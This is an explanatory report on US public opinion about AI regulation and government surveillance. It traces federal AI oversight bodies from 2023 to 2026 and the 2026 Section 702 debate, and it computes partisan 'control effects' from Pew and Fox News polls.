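# Whether trust in AI oversight depends on which party is in power

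## What trust in AI oversight means and how control of it changes hands

AI oversight is public regulation of the companies that build and sell AI systems, and checks on a government's own use of them. Elected politicians or their appointees run most of it. When an election replaces them, public trust in oversight may change even if the powers involved stay the same.

Suppose a government office tests new AI models before companies release them, and has the legal power to demand a company's own test results. The governing party then loses an election, and a new minister takes charge of the office, which keeps its staff, budget and legal power. A voter who backed the losing party and supported the office before the election may no longer support it. She may have good grounds, since the new minister could abuse the power, or she may simply be siding with her party. Either way, the office is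 easy to abolish if half the country rejects it after every election.

"Party in power" here means the party that holds the presidency or heads the government. In the United States, the other party can control Congress at the same time, as it will from January 2027.

### Three things people may trust

A person who says she trusts the government on AI could mean that she trusts it as a regulator, to write sensible rules for AI companies and punish those that break them. She could also mean that she trusts it as a user of AI, such as when the police search camera footage with facial recognition or an army lets software pick out targets. Or she may be thinking of the bodies that check the government: courts, legislatures, and the inspectors general who audit and investigate US agencies from the inside.

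Supporters of the party in power should think better of the government as both a regulator and a user of AI. They share more of its aims, so they expect to like more of its decisions. Their expected misuse, meaning how likely they think those in control are to abuse a power, should also be lower. For surveillance and weapons, this second reason probably matters more, because people who distrust the government may imagine themselves or their friends as targets.

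People can distrust AI regulators for opposite reasons. A Republican under a Democratic president may fear that the regulator will stifle AI companies or censor what their models produce, while a Democrat under a Republican president may fear that it will avoid any action the companies oppose. Both will tell a pollster that they have little confidence in the government to regulate AI, so the overall result won't show how many people hold each concern.

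For courts, legislatures and inspectors general, the expectation is reversed. A court that can stop abusive surveillance programmes will sometimes stop a useful one. People who trust the president worry mostly about losing useful programmes, while the president's opponents worry mostly about abuse, so the opponents should want stronger checks. They may still distrust the particular people who run those checks. A Democrat can want Congress to investigate a Republican president but not expect a Republican-led Congress to do it.

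Trust could shift this way without anyone being irrational. But partisan motivated reasoning, which means weighing information to reach the conclusion that suits one's party, would produce much the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Trust and legitimacy

Trust in a regulator is an expectation that it will decide competently and fairly. Legitimacy is acceptance, including by those who lost the election, that it has the right to decide. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other. A Republican may be sure that a Democratic appointee will write bad AI rules, yet think that companies must obey those rules until a court strikes them down or a new Congress repeals them. She has little trust in the regulator but considers it legitimate. Conversely, someone may expect an AI company's internal safety board to decide wisely but deny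 that it has any right to decide for the public.

Most survey questions about "confidence" measure trust rather than legitimacy. A fall in trust among the losers of an election is fairly ordinary, since they lost partly because other people wanted different decisions. To measure legitimacy, a pollster has to ask questions such as whether respondents would accept a ruling they disagreed with, or whether their party should close the agency when it next wins. A large drop in confidence among the losing side is therefore a warning that legitimacy may have fallen, but not proof.

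### Federal AI oversight in the United States, 2023 to 2027

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report how they trained and protected their most powerful models, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the secretary set other limits, this requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden also made it policy to manage the risks of the federal government's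 own use of AI. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities.

Biden's order largely did not cover independent agencies, which are public bodies whose leaders the head of government cannot freely dismiss. Its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, and Biden could only encourage them to help with risk assessments for critical infrastructure.

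The Department of Commerce announced a new AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It was to be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. According to the Department of Commerce (2023), the institute would develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide places for researchers to study emerging risks, and work with similar institutes abroad. The press release's headline began "At the Direction of President Biden". This phrase is a party cue, meaning information that a party or its leader supports or runs something. People who know nothing else about the institute can use it to decide what they think of the institute.

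Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump, a Republican, revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revoking order, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancelled 78 orders and memoranda in one list. The AI order is item (ggg), between one on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The revocation is hard to read as a considered judgment on AI policy, since nearly everything else on the list was also Biden's. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, dealt specifically with AI. In it, Trump told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

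The institute continued after the order it was supposed to serve had ended. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within NIST and keep testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) emphasised demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the assessment of foreign AI systems. The centre would also be industry's main point of contact in the government and would resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Its mission no longer included authenticating AI-generated content. Lutnick said of the old approach, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

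Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) thought that the administration had kept the commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, thought the institute's core mission continued under a new name and took its survival as a sign of bipartisan support. If MacKenzie is right, this is slight evidence for legitimacy, at least among politicians, because the winning party kept a version of what its predecessor had built despite disliking it.

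Policy changed again under the same president when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated it as a sharp turn. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. Trump added that nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

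That autumn, control of the testing centre moved closer to the president. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the technology news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move.

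In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISSI was never an independent agency in the sense above, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce answers to the president, so the line of command already ended in the White House, and the move shortened it.

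Congress changes hands next, when its new session convenes in January 2027. The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats, as Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. A change of control brings new committee leaders, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's guide *Preparing for Congressional Oversight and Investigations*. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, expected in *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) that under divided government committees might use AI hearings to investigate companies' dealings with the administration.

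Republicans will still be the party in power, because Trump remains president. But Democrats, who have had to rely on a Republican Congress to check him since January 2025, will run the congressional committees. Democrats' confidence in Congress as a check on the government's AI ought to rise in 2027, and Republicans' ought to fall.

### Measuring the effect of control

The voter in the opening example faced the same office with the same powers, but when the president changed in 2025, so did the order behind the institute, then its mission, and then its name. Such changes are the main weakness of the simplest method, which is to poll people before and after a change of government and compare the results. The Pew Research Center has polled on AI regulation both before and after the 2025 change. Polls like these record people's reactions to an actual government, but they also reflect everything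 else that happened in between, including new AI products, scandals, and people changing which party they say they support.

A survey experiment avoids this problem by asking everyone at the same time. The researchers randomly give people different versions of a text. One group might read that a Democratic president runs an AI surveillance programme, while another reads the same description with a Republican president. Because the versions are assigned randomly, any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the version. The method is somewhat unrealistic because respondents know who is actually president and have to imagine the alternative. If the text names a politician, they also react to that person's character and record, not only to the party.

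Both kinds of study can yield the same number, the control effect. For each party, take its supporters' approval when their own party is in power and subtract their approval when the other party is. Then average the two results:

control effect = ½ × [(D_own − D_other) + (R_own − R_other)]

D and R are the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who support a given form of AI oversight. In an invented example, 60% of Democrats support an AI regulator under a Democratic president and 45% support it under the Republican who follows, while Republican support rises from 40% to 51%. The differences are 60 − 45 = 15 points for Democrats and 51 − 40 = 11 points for Republicans, and the control effect is their average, 13 points.

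Now suppose that an AI scandal between the two polls also lowers support for the regulator by 8 points among everybody. In the second poll, 37% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans are in favour. Anyone looking only at Democrats would see a 23-point drop and attribute all of it to the new president. Republican support seems hardly to have changed, rising by 3 points, but the average of 23 and 3 is still 13.

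| Invented case | Democrats: Democratic president, then Republican | Republicans: Democratic president, then Republican | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 60, then 45 | 40, then 51 | 13 |
| Everyone falls by 8 | 60, then 37 | 40, then 43 | 13 |
| Democrats fall by 8, Republicans by 2 | 60, then 37 | 40, then 49 | 16 |

A trend t cancels out of the formula only if it is the same for both parties. It affects the second poll, when Democrats are out of power and Republicans are in, so it enters the formula once as −t and once as +t. In the last row, the scandal lowers trust in the regulator more among Democrats, so the control effect comes out 3 points too high, which is half the gap between the two parties' trends. A before-and-after poll alone cannot detect this error.

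News reports more often give the gap between the parties, which changes by twice the control effect. In the first row, Democrats are 20 points more favourable than Republicans under a Democratic president and 6 points less favourable under a Republican one, a swing of 26 points. The standing difference between the parties is the average over the two presidents, which is 7 points in the Democrats' favour. The more favourable party changes with the president only when the control effect is larger than the standing difference, as it is here (13 points against 7). Otherwise people still respond to who is in power, but the same party is more supportive under both presidents.

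An average can also hide a large gap between the parties. Differences of 26 points in one party and zero in the other also average 13, so each party's figure should be reported with the average. For questions about support for courts or inspectors general as checks on the government, the expected control effect is negative, because people are expected to want those checks less once their own side has won.

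## Support for surveillance when the presidency changes party

Pollsters have asked Americans about government surveillance under presidents of both parties since 2002, so the polling record is longer than the one for AI. The two subjects overlap because facial recognition and software that searches combined databases are both used for surveillance.

### The reversal between 2006 and 2013

In late 2005, journalists revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was monitoring some Americans' international calls and emails without court approval. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. In an ABC News and Washington Post poll in January 2006, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats called the monitoring acceptable. In June 2013, when Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president, a second NSA programme came to light that collected the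 telephone records of millions of Americans. This time 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats called the agency's activity acceptable, according to the Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013).

Democrats were 27 points more accepting of surveillance when their own party was in power, and Republicans 23 points, so the average control effect is 25 points. Republicans went from being 38 points more accepting than Democrats to 12 points less accepting. Acceptance among the whole public rose only from 51% to 56%, so the totals alone don't show this reversal.

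Sampling error can't explain a change this large. Pew interviewed 224 Republicans and 337 Democrats in 2013, with margins of error of 7.9 and 6.4 points. If the 2006 groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the control effect is roughly 7 points.

The questions are a bigger problem, because they described different programmes. In 2006 the pollsters asked about listening to the calls and reading the emails of people suspected of involvement with terrorism, "without first getting court approval to do so". In 2013 they asked about tracking the call records of millions of Americans under secret court orders. Regardless of who was president, a Democrat who cares most about courts could reject the first programme and accept the second, while a Republican who wants the government to spy on suspects but no one else could do the opposite.

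The wording of a poll question affects how much support such programmes get. Later in June 2013 Pew asked people whether they approved of the government collecting phone and internet data as part of its anti-terrorism efforts, and 48% did, 8 points fewer than had called the phone tracking acceptable earlier that month. In July Pew ran an experiment with different descriptions of the surveillance and reported in *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) that the description can have "a major effect" on support.

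Like a trend, a change in wording distorts the control effect only if it moves one party more than the other. The July poll allows a partial check, because Pew asked about approval again and published the results by party. In July, 57% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans approved, 7 and 8 points below the June figures for phone tracking. Replacing the June figures with these gives a control effect of 25.5 points, almost the same as before. The July question also left out the court orders. If Democrats had become more supportive in 2013 mainly because judges were involved, their support should have fallen more than Republicans' in July, and it didn't. This is only mild evidence, since other parts of the question also changed and six weeks of news came between the polls.

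Answers to the same question make a better comparison, and Pew has one such pair, from July 2002, under Bush, and June 2013, under Obama. It asked whether officials should be allowed to monitor everybody's emails and internet use if they said this could prevent a terrorist attack. Republican support fell from 53% to 45%, and Democratic support rose from 41% to 53%. The control effect is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the 2002 groups were similar in size to those in 2013.

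The 10-point estimate is probably low, for two reasons. The 2002 poll came less than a year after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when Democrats were probably more willing than usual to give a Republican president new powers. The question also described a hypothetical power, so people had less of a party cue than they did for a programme that Obama was publicly defending. With identical wording, the effect for the real NSA programmes is probably between 10 and 25 points.

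In 2013, Pew also asked whether the news media should report what they learn about the government's secret methods of fighting terrorism, and compared the answers with a Gallup poll from May 2006. Republicans became more supportive of such reporting once they were out of power, and Democrats became less supportive. The control effect is therefore negative, as one would expect for a check on the government.

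| Question | Republicans: under Bush, then Obama | Democrats: under Bush, then Obama | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA monitoring is acceptable (2006, 2013; different wording) | 75, then 52 | 37, then 64 | 25 |
| Government should be able to monitor everyone's email (2002, 2013) | 53, then 45 | 41, then 53 | 10 |
| Media should report secret anti-terrorism methods (2006, 2013) | 26, then 43 | 59, then 45 | −15.5 |

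All three comparisons span at least seven years, and opinions can change a lot in that time without any change of president. Pew also asked people whether they worried more that anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting civil liberties or that they did not go far enough to protect the country. Between October 2010 and July 2013, with Obama in office throughout, the share more worried about civil liberties rose from 25% to 43% among Republicans and from 33% to 42% among Democrats. The Republican share therefore rose 9 points more than the Democratic share, and a gap like that in the wider comparison would inflate the control effect by 4 or 5 points.

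The 2010 figures also don't fit a simple explanation based on party control. Obama had been president for almost two years, yet Republicans were still less worried about civil liberties than Democrats were. Their concern caught up only later, perhaps because of the 2013 revelations. It rose most, from 20% to 55%, among supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against big government. Because the movement grew in opposition to Obama, its supporters' distrust of government is hard to separate from their distrust of him. By July 2013, 78% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believed that the government was using the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism, which would fit Republicans expecting more misuse.

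### Surveys from 2020 to 2022

Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the University of Maryland ran two surveys of Americans only a year apart, in the summer of 2020 under Trump and the summer of 2021 under Biden. In the first survey, Republicans were 9 percentage points more likely than Democrats to accept the government collecting data on them to prevent terrorism, and in the second, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans. The gap between the parties swung by 18 points, so the control effect is half of that, 9 points, which is very close to the 10 points from Pew's repeated email question.

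*Political Affiliation Influences Our Fear of Data Collection*, the researchers' opinion article in Scientific American, gives no sample size, so the margin of error on the 9 points is unknown. The researchers report that the reversal remained after they controlled for age, gender, race, ethnicity and education. These controls guard against differences in the kinds of Republicans and Democrats each survey reached, but not against the effect of events between the surveys. On 6 January 2021, between the two surveys, a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. By that summer, a Democrat who heard the word "terrorism" may have thought of right-wing extremists, and a Republican may have worried about being taken for one. Both reactions would add to the measured effect of which party holds the presidency, even though neither is exactly a reaction to Biden being president.

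Opinion also shifted on whether DNA-testing companies should share customers' genetic data with law enforcement. In 2020 Republicans were more willing than Democrats to allow it. A year later Republicans had become less willing and Democrats more so. Most American police forces answer to a city, county or state, so a new president changes little about who would use the data. People who feared only what the president might do would have had little reason to change their minds.

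This fits the researchers' explanation that people use trust in their party as a shortcut when they can't follow what happens to their data. They think this is a bad shortcut because the same agencies, courts and laws govern surveillance whichever party wins, and presidents rarely make the decisions about a person's data. Their argument is reasonable for routine collection, but it is weaker if a president can put a loyal appointee in charge of the agencies and direct them against opponents, which Democrats in Congress said they feared in 2026.

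In late 2022, David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz surveyed 1,000 Americans as part of a five-country study. They described an imaginary government platform that combines facial recognition, video surveillance and government databases to identify and prosecute people who "violate law and order". In one version, they added that the system could identify people who had taken part in an unauthorised political protest. About 41% of the Americans who read this version approved, the lowest share in the five countries. Liberals were only slightly more favourable than conservatives, at 43% to 40%, as Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. Approval varied much more by age, with 33% of people under 30 approving, compared with 51% of those aged 60 and over.

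Karpa suggests that Democrats and Republicans were imagining different protesters. Democrats may have thought of the attack on the Capitol and Republicans of the Black Lives Matter protests against police violence, so each side could picture the system catching its opponents. The survey didn't ask people whom they had in mind, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. If it is right, people were judging the system by its likely targets, and the president's party mattered less because the description of the system already suggested who those targets might be.

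The control effect could have been large even though the gap was small, because Karpa and Rochlitz polled Americans only once, while Biden was president. Suppose that conservatives are 6 points more favourable than liberals to this kind of system, averaged over the two parties' presidencies, and that the control effect is 9 points, as in the Maryland surveys. Liberals would then be 3 points ahead under a Democratic president, as Karpa and Rochlitz found, and conservatives would be 15 points ahead under a Republican. A single survey under a Democrat would look almost the same if there were no control effect and no average difference between the groups, and a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

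Karpa also cites a polling series by Sean Westwood and Yphtach Lelkes that does cover a change of president. It tracks support for someone protesting without a permit against the opposing party. In late 2022, about 30% of both Democrats and Republicans supported this. By late 2025, with Trump back in office, support had risen above 40% among Democrats and fallen below 20% among Republicans. Protest is another check on those in power, and the control effect on this question is about −10 points or slightly stronger. If people judge a protest-tracking system by whom it would catch, liberals should like it much less now than in 2022.

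### The 2026 fight over Section 702

Congress debated a single surveillance power for much of 2026 under the same president. Since the party in power didn't change, any shift in support during that debate must have had another cause. But members of Congress, unlike poll respondents, can trade their votes for something.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies had about 350,000 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to somebody in the United States, the agencies collect that person's messages too, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search them without a warrant. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383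 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 under Biden, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025 under Trump.

The law was about to expire in April 2026. That month, Republican defections first defeated both a five-year and an 18-month extension (The Public's Radio, *House extends a controversial spy tool but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). On 29 April the House of Representatives passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. Forty-two Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans voted against (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). The Senate did not pass it in time, so the next day the House voted by 261 to 111 to extend the law until 12 June (Voteview, *119th Congress > House > Vote 515*, 2026). More than 90 Democrats supported this extension.

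Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the intelligence agencies. Pulte was a housing finance regulator with no national security experience, and critics had accused him of using sensitive government databases against Trump's opponents. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against advancing an extension. John Fetterman was the only Democrat who voted to advance it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026).

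The House rejected an extension to 2 July on 11 June, with 198 votes for and 218 against. It needed a two-thirds majority. Democrats split 7 to 199 and Republicans 190 to 19, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 11, 2026* (2026). The Intercept's *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine* (2026) names the seven Democrats who voted yes. At least 35 of the 42 Democrats who had voted for the April renewal therefore did not vote yes again. Only 15 members of either party missed the vote, according to the Congressional Record, so at least 20 of the 42 switched from yes to no. The Intercept reports dozens of reversals. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and until then one of the law's main defenders, was among those who switched.

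The extension fell 80 votes short of two-thirds, so it would have failed even if those 42 members, who have attracted the most attention, had all supported it. The larger loss was among the 90 or more Democrats who had accepted a short extension on 30 April. That vote is a fairer comparison than the vote on the three-year bill, because both short extensions only moved the expiry date. The three-year bill also changed some surveillance rules and banned a central bank digital currency, as Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 502* (2026) shows. Democratic support for a short extension fell from 90 or more votes to 7 in six weeks, under the same president.

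Pulte is the obvious reason for the switch. In a joint statement quoted in Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline*, Himes and four other senior Democrats said that Trump had apparently promoted him because he was willing to search government databases for dirt on the president's enemies. Before Pulte's selection, Republicans had been close to a bipartisan majority for a longer renewal. The Democrats who switched had already been willing to leave the power with Trump's administration, but not with this appointee. A general dislike of the other party can't explain the switch, since that dislike was just as strong in April.

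Fear of Pulte doesn't fully explain the "no" votes either, because voting no did little to keep him from getting the data. In March, the court that supervises the programme had approved it for a year, and the law lets collection continue until that approval expires, even if Section 702 has lapsed. Republican leaders had proposed the three-week extension to give Trump time to find a permanent replacement for Pulte, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). Refusing it makes more sense as pressure on Trump than as protection from Pulte. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said there was "nothing really to talk about" until Trump dropped Pulte. Hours after the vote, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, to the permanent post.

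Bargaining and fear can go together. Democrats could have demanded many things for their votes, and they first asked that Pulte not run the intelligence agencies. But individual members may have been following their leaders. Jeffries let them vote as they liked in April, but in June the leadership issued a forceful statement against the extension hours before the vote. One Democratic staff member told The Intercept that the difference was "night and day". Campaigners had also been pressing Democrats to oppose the law, and some of its former supporters faced serious primary challengers. The roll call does not show whether a member switched for one of these reasons or out of fear of Pulte.

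Republican opposition barely changed between April and June, with 22 votes against the three-year bill and 19 against the short extension. Seven Republican senators also helped to block the law on 5 June. Their main objection was that the government could use it to spy on Americans without a warrant. One of the seven, Mike Lee of Utah, wrote: "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA." These members voted against a power that their own party's president wanted, so party loyalty has limits. But they were a small minority, and The Intercept notes that Republican opposition to the law had dwindled once Trump took office, which is consistent with a control effect among politicians.

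The law lapsed on 12 June. Renewal still looked likely for a few days, since Clayton's nomination seemed to have settled the quarrel over Pulte. Sledge reports in *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (2026) that Trump then put Clayton's nomination on hold and announced that he would not sign a renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, an unrelated bill of voting restrictions. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was disappointed that the easiest route to a renewal had closed. He evidently did not object to giving the power back to the Trump administration once someone other than Pulte was to lead the intelligence agencies.

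Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by November Pulte had left after leading the office only briefly, and that Himes and Warner both wanted Congress to renew the law before the end of the year. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected, and negotiators still had not settled the matter on 18 November. Meanwhile, collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

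Himes wants to renew the law while Republicans still run both chambers of Congress, which runs against the usual pattern. Democrats take control in January, and he is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, so someone who trusted surveillance more when his own party supervised it would wait. But Himes expects a Democratic Congress to insist on new restrictions, and said that early next year "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, opposes a renewal this year without major reforms. The two men belong to the same party and face the same president, so their disagreement must come from their views of the surveillance power itself.

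## Confidence in AI regulation before and after the 2025 change of government

In American polls from before and after 2025, confidence in AI regulation depends on who is president about as much as views of surveillance do, even though surveillance threatens an ordinary voter more than rules for AI companies do.

### The same questions under Biden and Trump

The Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024, under Biden, and again in February 2026, under Trump, how confident they were in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

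The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in AI regulation was 20 points higher under a Republican president (74%) than under a Democratic one (54%). Among Republicans, the share was 9 points higher under a Democratic president (70%) than under a Republican one (61%). The control effect is the average of these two differences, 14.5 points. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in 2026. If the 2024 sample was about as large, the margin of error on the control effect is 2 or 3 points.

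Distrust changed more than twice as much among Democrats as among Republicans. A 5.5-point rise in distrust in both parties, unrelated to the election, would explain the difference. Distrust among the whole public did rise by a similar amount, from 62% to 67%. But two polls can't show whether this happened or whether there was no general trend and Democrats reacted more strongly to Trump than Republicans had to Biden.

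Most Democrats and Republicans lacked confidence even when their own party held the presidency. In 2024, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in Biden's government, and in 2026, 61% of Republicans had little or none in Trump's. These figures average 57.5%, compared with 72% for the party out of power. If the party in power made no difference and each party gave its average answer under every president, about 65% of Americans would still lack confidence. For a regulator that needs public trust, this general distrust is a bigger problem than the part that changes with elections.

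In a second pair of polls, Fox News asked registered voters how confident they were that the government could "properly regulate" AI. In April 2023, under Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence or some. In June 2025, under Trump, 30% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans did. The parties' figures almost exactly swapped, while the share of all voters who were confident barely changed, from 39% to 38%. The control effect is 20.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points because each poll had only about 1,000 voters.

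In each of these polls, about half of the president's party was confident in AI regulation, a slightly higher share than Pew found. By January 2026, only 36% of all voters were confident, according to Fox News. The main groups in which a majority was confident were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who call themselves very conservative (52%).

"The government" could mean the president, the agencies or Congress. In December 2025 the advocacy group Tech Oversight commissioned a poll that asked about "the Trump Administration" instead. In *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), 36% of registered voters had at least a fair amount of trust in the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Fox found the same percentage for the federal government a month later. The match may be a coincidence, since the answer options differed, but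 it would make sense if many people think of the president when a pollster mentions the government.

### AI companies as a comparison

Republicans may have become more positive about AI itself between the two Pew polls, and Democrats more wary. Pew also asked about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which helps to check this because no president runs those companies. The share with little or no confidence in them fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The same calculation as before gives an effect of 6.5 points for this control question. The overall share stayed at 59%.

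Attitudes to AI itself moved by a similar amount. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The control effect on concern is 7 points. The change of president probably did not cause all of that, because Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president.

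| Question | Republicans: under Biden, then Trump | Democrats: under Biden, then Trump | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew, 2024 and 2026) | 70, then 61 | 54, then 74 | 14.5 |
| Confident that the government can properly regulate AI (Fox News, 2023 and 2025) | 31, then 52 | 50, then 30 | 20.5 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew, 2024 and 2026) | 60, then 53 | 59, then 65 | 6.5 |
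| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2023 and 2025) | 59, then 50 | 46, then 51 | 7 |

If the 6.5 points for companies reflect how each party feels about AI in general, subtracting them from the 14.5 points for government leaves 8 points that come from who runs the government. But this subtraction removes too much if people see the companies as allies of the president. A Democrat may distrust AI companies because she thinks they are close to Trump, in which case part of the 6.5 points would also come from who runs the government.

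Some evidence suggests that people judge the companies this way. The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of the most visible brands in America. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also had growing gaps in the same direction. Anthropic, which entered the ratings in 2026, had a gap of 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses.

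Anthropic's small gap suggests that a company's relations with the administration also matter, since a general Republican warming to AI should have helped Anthropic as much as OpenAI. But Anthropic is only one company, has no earlier rating, and has a much better overall reputation than OpenAI, ranking 15th to OpenAI's 68th. The part of Pew's control effect that is specific to government is therefore probably between 8 and 14.5 points.

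### Whether Democrats were judging the policy

Trump changed AI policy as well as the people in charge of it, revoking Biden's AI order on his first day. Democrats may have lost confidence because they disliked the deregulation, and they might have been just as critical of a Democratic president who did the same. This explanation is more likely because Pew asked about regulating AI effectively, and a person can reasonably doubt that officials who want less regulation will do that.

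The dates of the Fox polls count somewhat against this explanation. Biden had not yet signed his order in April 2023, and Trump had revoked it by June 2025, so its reporting requirements did not apply to AI companies during either poll. Yet the control effect was larger than in Pew's polls. People can't have been comparing a period with Biden's rules to one without them. They may have been judging what each president intended to do, since Biden's administration had already set out a blueprint for safe and fair AI before the first poll.

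In late March 2025, about nine weeks into Trump's term, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop). Trump had announced a change of direction, but few people could have seen any results from it.

The same survey asked about the European Union, which has much stricter AI rules, and found that 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Neither American party runs the EU, so Democrats can't have been favoring their own side. Their answers fit a preference for strict regulation, but also a more general liking for international bodies. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026 about six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.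 Comparable party figures from before 2025 would show whether Democrats turned towards the EU when Trump won or had already trusted it.

Policy explains the change in Republicans' confidence less well. In early 2026, 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet Republicans had become more confident in the government while it was withdrawing rules. If they were judging it by how much it regulated, more of them should have been disappointed. The rise in confidence could have come mostly from the 39% who thought the amount of regulation was about right, but Pew and Fox didn't ask the questions that would show whether it did.

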